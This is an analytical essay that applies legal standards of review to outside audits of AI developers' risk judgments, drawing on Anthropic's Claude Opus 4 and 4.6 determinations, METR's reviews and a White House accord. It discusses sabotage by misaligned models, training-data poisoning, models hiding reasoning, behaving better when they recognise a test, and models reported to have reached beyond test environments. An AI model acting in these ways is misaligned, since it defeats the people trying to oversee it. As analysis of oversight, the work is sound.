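# Standards of Review for Outside Scrutiny of AI Developers' Risk Judgments

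## What AI developers decide about risk, and who outside checks it

A standard of review determines how far a reviewer may substitute its own judgment for that of the original decision-maker. The term comes from law. A US appeals court, for instance, interprets a statute afresh but accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Outside reviewers of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. These companies decide for themselves whether a new model has become dangerous enough to need special protection, and whether the protection they have built is adequate. Both decisions rest on expert judgment and incomplete evidence, so a reviewer can either make the judgment again or ask only whether the company's judgment was reasonable.

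A developer's safety framework is its published policy for making decisions about risk, covering thresholds, safeguards and who makes the final decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own under other names. Frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set by the developer in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of models to work autonomously. For each area the company had to choose an AI Safety Level (ASL), a numbered standard of safeguards and security that gets stricter as the number rises.

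To apply such a policy, a developer has to make two kinds of risk determination: whether a model crosses a threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A developer can get the first right and the second wrong, for example by judging a model's abilities correctly but trusting a filter that a patient attacker can get around.

Developers document their reasoning in two main forms. A risk report states how much risk a developer thinks its models pose and why. Anthropic (2025) piloted this form with a report on the risk that misaligned autonomous actions by Claude Opus 4 could cause catastrophic damage. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It must reach that conclusion, whereas a risk report can conclude that a model poses a worryingly high risk. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic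 argues that its safeguards meet the ASL-3 standard for CBRN risks, which comes close to a safety case for that one determination. The public version is redacted and contains less than the internal one on proprietary matters, information that attackers could use, and analyses still in progress, so outsiders with only the public version are reviewing a less complete argument than the one the company relied on.

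### The decision on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said openly that it did not know whether the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. It explained this in its *System Card* (2025), which contains test results and reasoning for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and was published with them.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, an internal group, tested the models and reported its findings. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticized that report. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision, with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust overseeing. The testers examined many snapshots of each model from different points in training, including versions without safety training, which refuse less and so reveal more of what the model can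 do. They compiled the scores that any snapshot had achieved into a single capabilities report. Anthropic rightly calls this approach conservative, but it was also a choice, and a team that counted only the final version would have reported different scores to the decision-makers.

Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4 and for ASL-3 safeguards on Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2. It had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the CBRN threshold that requires ASL-3. Because it could not clearly rule the risk out, it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action." In the system card's account of the decision, the reasons are mostly comparisons with earlier models. Opus 4 did better on virus acquisition tasks and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers, and several outside testing partners told the company that it performed qualitatively differently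 from any model they had tried before. The account gives no score at which ASL-3 would have become necessary.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy lets it deploy a model under a higher standard even if it is not sure the model needs it. The company may then remove or adjust the protections if later testing shows that the model fell short of the threshold. In its longer report on the activation, Anthropic added that its first implementation of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect." The protections could therefore be sufficient without being perfect, and someone had to judge how much imperfection was tolerable.

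Anthropic also changed the standard itself on May 14, 2025, about a week before the release. It amended a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer has to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company described the revision as minor, and perhaps it was. But a reviewer who asks only whether the safeguards met the standard would not consider whether the company should have narrowed that standard just before having to meet it.

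### Why test scores do not settle the question

Developers write thresholds in prose rather than as numbers that a model either reaches or does not. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical article from the time of the release, reports that the ASL-3 threshold was meant in part to catch systems that could "substantially increase" someone's ability to do harm of this kind. No test score marks the point at which an increase becomes substantial.

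The tests are also indirect. Nobody can ethically check whether a model helps people build a biological weapon by having them build one, so evaluators use proxy tasks. Anthropic's system card covers ten sets of biological tests, including long virology problems, knowledge questions, attempts to get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies do, and a trial measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model, in acquiring bioweapons. Inferring real uplift from these proxies requires a theory about what holds would-be attackers back, and experts disagree about that. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, a short essay on how Anthropic words these classifications, mentions disagreement over tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that laboratory workers pick up by practice and rarely write down. The essay is no authority on biology, but the disagreement affects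 how to interpret a score. A high score on written virology questions is alarming if tacit knowledge matters less than people assume, but less so if tacit knowledge is the main barrier, because the model would not have removed it.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. While a model still fails at tasks easier than the dangerous one, the developer has decent grounds for ruling a threshold out. Once the model passes nearly all of those easier tasks, the developer loses those grounds, but the results still don't prove that the model can do the dangerous task. Anthropic has described being in roughly this position with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the threshold for AI research and development, which concerns a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers. The company determined that the model does not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was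 becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It therefore decided to stop relying on those assessments alone and to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

In one set of tests, Anthropic gave Opus 4 plainly harmful requests, one prompt at a time. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of them without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% with them. The margins of error, about 0.3 percentage points either way, overlap. The safeguards did block every harmful response to the biology prompts, which is somewhat encouraging. But Anthropic built the ASL-3 measures to guard against extended, end-to-end weapons work, and single direct requests don't closely resemble the attempts of someone who spends weeks on a project and rephrases every request that fails.

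Finally, much of the evidence arrives after the decision. Anthropic kept testing Opus 4's CBRN abilities after the model went on sale. It finalized its pilot report on the model on October 26, 2025, five months after release, using evidence up to August 20. The delay did little harm in this case, since the company had already determined that Opus 4 did not cross the ASL-4 threshold for AI research and its policy did not yet require the report. But five months would be a long time to have a model closer to the threshold in use before the full argument exists.

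### Who checks, and what they have to answer

Four sorts of outsider might review a risk determination, and they do not all face the same question.

Contracted evaluators come closest to the decision. They test models, try to break safeguards and sometimes critique the developer's reasoning, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did for the pilot report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it lets outsiders see the material and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions." Anthropic is inviting them to form a view on the risk, but it leaves open how much weight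 they should give the company's own view. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it conceded much of this, acknowledging that there are as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

Auditors traditionally have the narrower job of comparing an organization's controls or statements with written criteria and giving an opinion on whether they match. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assurance, imagines an evaluator who finds a serious vulnerability that the developer disputes. Desai says that the evaluator must be free to stand by the finding, but that the developer still decides whether to test further, fix the problem or restrict the release.

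Regulators ask whether a company has met its legal duties, which for AI developers now come mainly from US state laws and the European Union. The US federal government has so far concentrated on incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's AI task force began work in October on a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The Commerce Department has its own technical body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The center is formally independent, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so it is unclear whose judgment a review by the center would represent.

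Courts come last, usually after harm has occurred and someone has sued. A judge or jury would have to decide whether the company took the care the law requires, quite possibly years after the release. They would also know what the model went on to do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The government's later statements list SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) noted that the signing followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding," and *Trump's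 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

The signatories promised four layers of control, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
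2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

Outside review depends on the third layer, which specifies neither the form of the auditor's conclusion nor a standard for reaching it. "As intended" presumably means as intended by the company. On a narrow reading, the auditor checks that the company ran the tests it planned to run and that its monitors were switched on. A company could pass that audit with a threshold determination that most experts would reject, because the auditor would not review the determination itself. On a wider reading, the auditor also considers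 whether the controls achieve their purpose. The first layer, which includes monitoring of capabilities, is meant to keep models from doing certain things, so an auditor might say that controls that fail to prevent those things are not operating as intended. That auditor would be close to deciding for itself whether the safeguards are sufficient. The wording does not settle which reading the signatories meant.

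Desai also found that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, and that it has no rule for conflicts of interest. Desai's firm would gain from stricter rules on all of these, but readers can easily confirm the gaps in the text. Some of them may close in time. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Until the gaps close, the companies being audited will largely write the criteria for their own audits.

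The accord set no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the task force on December 3, 2026, and Stan (2026) listed them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee should also meet by that date to review compliance with the accord, though the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim" for this. The order is a little odd, since the companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably apply. The statement also describes the work as monitoring "model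 safety," which sounds broader than the work described in the accord. Stan also pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Suppose one of these reviewers reads everything Anthropic had on Claude Opus 4.6 and concludes that the company should not have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked, so a competent reviewer could reach that conclusion even if nobody had misread a test or hidden a result. The company may also have talked itself into the convenient answer. These two cases look much alike from outside, and the accord has no rule for telling them apart. Is a reviewer's disagreement enough to show that the developer was wrong?

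## How closely a reviewer can look: from starting afresh to checking for reasonableness

Under the strictest legal standard, a reviewer can reject a judgment simply because they disagree with it. Every other standard requires something more than disagreement, and the standards differ in how much more. For example, suppose a developer's safety framework sets a capability threshold at an uplift of 2.0, meaning that novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory task as novices with only the internet. The developer runs two trials. The larger gives an uplift of 1.8 and the smaller 2.3. The developer sets the smaller trial aside because several people in the group using the model turned out to have laboratory training, and it determines that the model is below the threshold. It has also consulted an outside biologist and obtained its safety officer's signature,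 as its framework requires.

### Six standards applied to one decision

In de novo review, the reviewer decides the question from scratch and gives the developer's answer no weight. Canadian courts call this correctness review, and Torys' *SCC re-rewrites the standard of review* (2019), a law firm's summary, describes it as conducting "the analysis afresh." A reviewer who thinks laboratory training explains little of the gap between the two trials might settle on an uplift of 2.1 and overturn the decision.

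Clear error is the US standard for reviewing a trial judge's findings of fact. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as whether the reviewing judge has a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. A reviewer who leans toward 2.1 but sees why the developer excluded the smaller trial has no such conviction, so the developer's decision stands.

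US courts often review government agencies' findings for substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a "reasonable mind might accept" as adequate to support the conclusion. The larger trial probably meets that test even if the reviewer thinks its conclusion is more likely wrong than right. It might not meet the test if it had only six participants.

Reasonableness review depends more on the explanation. In the leading Canadian case, *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that a court must focus on the decision actually made and the justification offered for it, not on what the court would have concluded itself. Caselaw.Ninja's *Distinguishing Reasonableness from Correctness* reproduces the passage. In the invented case, the reviewer would ask whether the developer explained the exclusion. If the developer reported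 1.8 and dropped the 2.3 without saying so, the reviewer could reject the decision even if there were good grounds for the exclusion. Hard-look review in US courts is a demanding form of reasonableness review.

A test of irrationality is much easier for the developer to pass. A Federalist Society commentary gives the example of jury verdicts, which a court sets aside only if convinced that "no rational person" could have found as the jury did. The developer would fail this test only if, say, both trials had come out far above 2.0 and it had offered no reason to doubt them.

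Finally, a reviewer can check only whether the developer followed its procedure. Here the developer ran the trials, consulted the biologist and got the signature, so it passes. It would have passed even if both trials had shown an uplift of 4.0. A developer that forgot to consult the biologist would fail with an uplift of only 1.1, though it would pass under every other standard.

The ranking is less firm in the middle. In *Zurko* the justices called the difference between clear error and substantial evidence "a subtle one." Apart from the case before them, they found no instance in which a reviewing court had conceded that the choice between the two changed the outcome. One judge thought he had found such a case but later corrected himself. The justices suggested that other things often matter more, such as whether a finding depends on the agency's expertise and whether anyone inside the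 agency had reviewed it. In more than three quarters of the 89 pre-1947 patent appeals they examined, the court cited agreement between two or more tribunals within the patent office as a reason for deference.

A reviewer of an AI developer might reasonably give some credit for the same thing, for instance when a second internal team has looked for flaws in the first team's report and reached the same view. But the reviewer should probably give less credit, because both teams work for the company that wants to release the model, whereas the patent office has no product that depends on its decision.

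When a threshold is written in prose, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the model has crossed it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar kind of question in a recent asylum case, *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). An immigration judge believed a Salvadoran man's account of threats from a hitman but concluded that the threats did not amount to "persecution," which asylum requires. Appeals courts had split over whether to decide that question afresh. The justices unanimously held that courts must uphold the agency's whole determination unless any reasonable adjudicator "would be compelled to conclude to the contrary." They did not review the agency's definition of persecution, and the government agreed that courts decide such purely legal questions for themselves.

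A reviewer of AI risk could divide the work the same way, deciding for itself what "substantially increase" means and deferring to the developer on whether the test results reach that level. The ruling rests on the wording and history of one immigration statute, so it is a model for AI review but not legal authority for it. Congress wrote the word "persecution," whereas a developer writes its own thresholds, so a reviewer who also defers on what they mean lets the company reinterpret them after seeing the results.

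### Evidence, rework and weight

A "deeper" review can mean that the reviewer sees more evidence, redoes more of the work, or gives the developer's conclusion less weight. People tend to confuse these. The immigration statute treats the first and third separately, with one provision limiting the court to the record on which the agency based its order and another setting the weight of the agency's findings. Similarly, an evaluator could read every internal document at an AI company, rerun nothing and still reject the company's determination, or rerun every test and then accept the company's interpretation of the results.

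Six outside reviewers judged a Google DeepMind safety case afresh. DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers worked mainly from published documents, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They drew up their own account of how the model might cause harm and searched for counterexamples to DeepMind's argument, without giving its conclusion any special weight. But they could only partly describe the system they were judging. For example, they could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

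Deference makes less sense the more new evidence a reviewer has. A disappointed patent applicant can go to a trial court with evidence that the patent office never saw, and the justices noted in *Zurko* that the trial judge then becomes a factfinder. An evaluator who runs new tests is in a similar position. The developer never considered those results, so the evaluator has no judgment about them to defer to.

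### A margin for disagreement

A hypothetical example shows the benefits and drawbacks of deference. The threshold is again 2.0, and the developer has judged the uplift to be below it. The reviewer makes its own estimate of the uplift with a standard error of 0.3, so about two thirds of its estimates would fall within 0.3 of the true value. It overturns the developer's judgment only if its estimate exceeds 2.0 plus a margin, m. With m = 0, the reviewer follows its own estimate, as in de novo review. A larger m means more deference.

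If the true uplift is 2.2, the developer's judgment is wrong, and the reviewer overturns it 75% of the time at m = 0 but only 16% of the time at m = 0.5. If the true uplift is 1.8, the judgment is right, and the reviewer overturns it 25% of the time at m = 0 and 1% of the time at m = 0.5. The wide margin almost eliminates wrongful reversals, but the reviewer then misses about five in six real errors.

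The best margin depends on how often the developer is right, how noisy the reviewer's estimates are, and how much each kind of mistake costs. If we assume for simplicity that the true uplift is either 1.8 or 2.2, the margin with the lowest expected cost is

m = (s² / 0.4) × ln[(p / (1 − p)) × (W / M)]

Here s is the reviewer's standard error, p is the probability that a "below" determination is correct, W is the loss from wrongly overturning the developer, and M is the loss from missing a real error. The 0.4 is the gap between the two possible true values.

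| How often "below" is correct | Reviewer's standard error | Cost of a miss compared with a wrongful reversal | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | Equal | 0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | Equal | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.3 | Equal | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.6 | Equal | 1.98 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 10 times as high | −0.02 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 20 times as high | −0.18 |

Developer bias matters because it changes p. A company that leans toward "below" will give that answer in more of the doubtful cases and be right less often when it does, so the reviewer should defer less. Noise in the reviewer's estimate has a strong effect because the standard error is squared. A reviewer whose standard error doubles to 0.6 should overturn only at estimates of about 4.0, which it will almost never see, so it would do about as well to accept the developer's answer without doing a review.

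A reviewer should defer less when a miss does more harm than a wrongful reversal. If it does ten times as much harm, even a developer that is right nine times out of ten should get no deference. At twenty times, the margin turns negative, and the reviewer should overturn the developer on some estimates slightly below the threshold. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 followed similar logic. The main difficulty in using the formula is estimating p, since reviewers seldom find out whether past determinations were right.

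The formula covers only "below" determinations, and a reviewer may want to treat "above" differently. Spitzer and Talley (2000), in *Judicial Auditing*, compared two reasons for scrutinizing lower decision-makers: imprecision and ideological bias. Review for imprecision tends to be evenhanded, while review for bias tends to depend on which way the first decision went. Commercial bias should work much like ideological bias. A developer that wants to release a model but still says "above" has decided against its own interest, so a reviewer can usually accept that answer and spend its time on the "below" determinations.

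How closely a review team looks also depends on who sits on it. *Left, Right, and Center* (Spitzer and Talley, 2011) models appeals panels whose judges can put extra effort into "another draw" on the facts, which might mean reading the record more closely or considering late studies. Judges whose outlook is far from the panel's middle have more reason to make that effort, and what they learn can change the votes of colleagues who would not have made it. An AI review team without a committed skeptic may therefore look less closely, whatever standard it officially applies.

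My illustration also ignores how developers respond to being reviewed. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) found that a higher court's power to reverse quickly and without effort can make lower courts more compliant but can also distort their decisions. Fear of reversal might lead a developer to test more carefully, but it might also lead the developer to say "above" whenever it expects a hasty reviewer to object.

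### Where the AI proposals fall

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor examines the developer's own work. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or conduct a "holistic review" of the reasoning from results to conclusion. Holistic review is close to reasonableness review. The forum wants assessors to look for faults such as circular arguments, selective use of evidence, and treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Rerunning tests takes far more work, but it defers at least as much to the developer's method, because the assessor uses the developer's prompts and scoring.

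In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses its own methods or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user might. This makes its review of the evidence de novo, although it may still leave the determination to the developer. The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a threshold, and that models near or past one might benefit from a robustness assessment as well. This is sensible, since a small error is more likely to change the conclusion when a model is near the threshold. But someone must first estimate how near the model is, and that estimate will usually be the developer's.

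In the forum's third category, supplementation, the assessor supplies expertise that the developer lacks and helps it make the original decision, so this is not really review. If the assessor later reviews that decision, it is partly checking its own work.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) is about compliance reviews, which establish whether a company follows its safety framework and are near the procedural end of the range. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. One of its mock checklists is for keeping a safety case accurate after release. The reviewer marks five controls yes or no, including whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case and whether it holds a meeting after each release.

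Homewood and colleagues also describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a compliance review. The minimalist reviewer uses sources such as organization charts and board minutes. The comprehensive reviewer adds internal reports, staff interviews, walkthroughs of how the work is done, and technical material such as evaluation results and system logs. This reviewer sees far more evidence but gives the developer's judgment nearly the same weight, because the question is still whether the company did what it promised. However, if the promise is vague, such as a commitment to keep risk "acceptable," the reviewer must decide what it means before checking compliance, and the compliance review starts to become an adequacy review. Homewood and colleagues recognize this difficulty and warn that without clearer definitions such reviews could become box-ticking exercises.

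*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system and accept most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2, they spend months, read internal documents, interview staff and rely mainly on evidence they gather directly. AAL-3 requires years of continuous access, and at AAL-4 auditors should be able to detect even well-resourced deception. The paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible as of January 2026.

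A higher AAL does not necessarily mean less deference to the company. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors make their own finding on the substance: they found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. In the sample for AAL-2, they reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. The second conclusion has much better evidence behind it, but a reader can't tell from its wording whether the auditors would have made the same decision as the company.

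A standard can also be stricter on paper than in practice when review takes a lot of resources. Talley's *A Model of Hierarchical Judicial Auditing* studies how real authority, as opposed to formal authority, is divided between lower and higher courts under those conditions. Similarly, if an auditor is told to decide afresh but has only three weeks and can access the model only through its interface, the developer keeps much of the real authority even though the auditor has the formal authority.

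### Expertise against self-interest

The case for deference begins with insiders' greater knowledge of their systems. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that internal teams know their systems deeply and says that outside assessment does not replace internal processes. Its members are the companies under review, but DeepMind's experience supports their claim, since its outside reviewers could not establish some basic facts about the system they were reviewing. In the margin model, a reviewer who lacks such knowledge has a large standard error, and if the error is large enough, the reviewer will mostly replace good judgments with worse ones. Courts gave much the same reason for deferring to the patent office on technical matters.

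However, outsiders know too little partly because the developer decides what they see, and a company that withholds material should not get deference on that ground. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. Reviewers can also be experts, like the court that specializes in patent appeals. The justices in *Zurko* thought that court's experience might do more for proper review than a somewhat stricter standard would.

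The case for starting afresh rests on the fact that a developer gains from releasing its model, while many of the people a mistaken release could harm had no part in the decision. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies "checking their own homework" in other industries. DeepMind's reviewers mention both conflicted incentives and confirmation bias, which can affect even people who are trying to be fair.

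Even a company with unbiased estimates will tend to accept more risk than outsiders would, because it bears most of the losses from delaying a release but only part of the harm from an attack on them. A reviewer can therefore trust the company's measurements without accepting its view of how sure it needs to be.

I think the best reason not to choose one standard for the whole determination is that a developer's experts have a strong claim to deference on how a trial ran and what the model did in it, but no special knowledge of how much danger other people should have to live with. Google DeepMind has acknowledged something like this, writing that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and belongs to society. Its safety case then left "severe harm" undefined, so the outside reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths,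 or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

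## What outside reviewers of AI risk judgments have done so far

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It named no standard of review in any of them and never stated how much weight it gave the company's own judgment. But each verdict implies a standard, because it depends on what METR accepted as a good enough reason to disagree with Anthropic.

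### Two reviews of sabotage risk

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a report on Claude Opus 4 that the company wrote as practice for duties its scaling policy might later impose. Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also made three general claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable on complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous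 goals that persist across interactions.

METR saw much more than the public did. It read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal critique by the Alignment Stress Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which METR's conclusion would depend, and followed up on some of the answers in writing and in calls. Among other things, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. All of this nonpublic evidence came from Anthropic, and METR could not publish the checklist answers, so the review offers little protection against a company that lies.

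METR graded each claim on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with Anthropic's assessment of all nine pathways, and it "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It worried most that Opus 4 might be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not have made obvious. METR thought this unlikely, and the concern only slightly lowered its confidence in the conclusion.

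Some of METR's smaller objections show how closely it read Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, and METR answered that this is barely evidence about whether a model can do complex work. METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone paid for an elaborate setup, such as a consensus vote over 1,000 attempts. It then explained why even that ability would not be strong evidence of a sabotage risk.

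The grades for evidence and reasoning resemble hard-look review. The grade for agreement is closer to de novo review, since METR gave its own view of the question and allowed for support "from other sources" than the report. But the grading scale linked the two kinds of review, because METR reserved its worst grade, "critical," for flaws severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Anthropic could not have received that grade for reaching a true conclusion by bad reasoning if METR knew from other sources that the conclusion was true.

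The agreement is also imprecise. Anthropic called the risk "very low." METR's review called it "low" in the summary and "very low" later on. Neither gave a probability, so readers cannot tell whether they meant one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

METR also helped edit the report it was reviewing. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the risk report, but readers learn less about how sound Anthropic's judgment was before METR got involved. For its next two reviews, METR instead published one document on the report as it had received it and another on the corrected report, and told readers to rely on the first.

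METR used this arrangement in March 2026 to review Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again had an unredacted copy and other internal material, and it also drew on its own evidence, including a measurement of the length of software tasks the model could complete (METR, 2026) and preliminary results from unreleased tests. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. METR knew of some mild misbehavior that the tests had missed and suspected there was more.

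METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it released Opus 4.6. METR was therefore judging whether the conclusion was true in March, not whether Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. A de novo review that admits new evidence can take those weeks of use into account, but a reasonableness review limited to the evidence the decision-maker had cannot.

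### A conclusion without enough evidence

The two questions got different answers in May 2026, when METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development (R&D). The company claimed there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any domain. METR had additional nonpublic material from Anthropic and some from its previous review.

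Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk, for several reasons:

- **The sample was too small.** Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company asks 15 randomly chosen researchers whether the model could do their job, and all of them say no. The share of all researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, using the usual 95% limit.
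- **The answer options were too coarse.** If people can only say whether a model fully automates their work, a model that does a tenth of it and one that does nine tenths will get the same answer.
- **The framing could affect the answers.** Someone asked whether a model could replace them may think of the one thing it does badly and say no, even if it has doubled their output.
- **People are poor judges of such things.** METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

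METR also found a gap in the overall argument. AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that acceleration could contribute to the same danger. Even a perfect survey showing that the model had replaced nobody would not have ruled out such acceleration.

Anthropic's summary also miscounted one respondent's unanswered question as a negative response. Correcting such an error in the invented survey would leave 14 answers instead of 15 and raise the upper limit from 18% to 19%. The real miscount may have had just as little effect on the result, but it made the evidence look slightly stronger than it was, in the company's favor. Someone who reads only a survey's summary can't catch such an error.

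METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" that the risk was very low if it had to rely solely on the evidence in the report. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence that Opus 4.6 was incapable of R&D in key domains. This evidence included METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any such domain. METR's evaluations probably deserve more weight than the absence of reports, which is fairly weak evidence about use inside a company because a company need not announce that it has automated its research.

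Anthropic would have lost under reasonableness review but won under de novo review. This is unusual, since people normally think of de novo review as the harsher of the two. It is harsher when the reviewer disagrees with a well-argued decision, but more lenient when a badly argued decision turns out to be right.

A reviewer who agrees with the conclusion about Opus 4.6 still has reason to examine the survey behind it, because a developer will use much the same method on its next model, when there may be no months of harmless public use to make up for a weak argument. METR therefore recommended larger surveys with finer answer options and different framing, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* no longer objects to the miscount but still finds that Anthropic did not adequately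 support its conclusion.

### The factor-of-two threshold

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, covers the part on misaligned models. Anthropic's case there consists of eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer with a single document can check whether its argument is coherent and whether it leaves something out, but has to take most of the facts on trust. Such limited access suits a reasonableness review better than a fresh decision.

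METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) drew on much more information, because Anthropic had shared the private version of the report and extensive internal data. The dispute was over a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic had revised since its previous risk report. The test is whether progress has become twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a developer can cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

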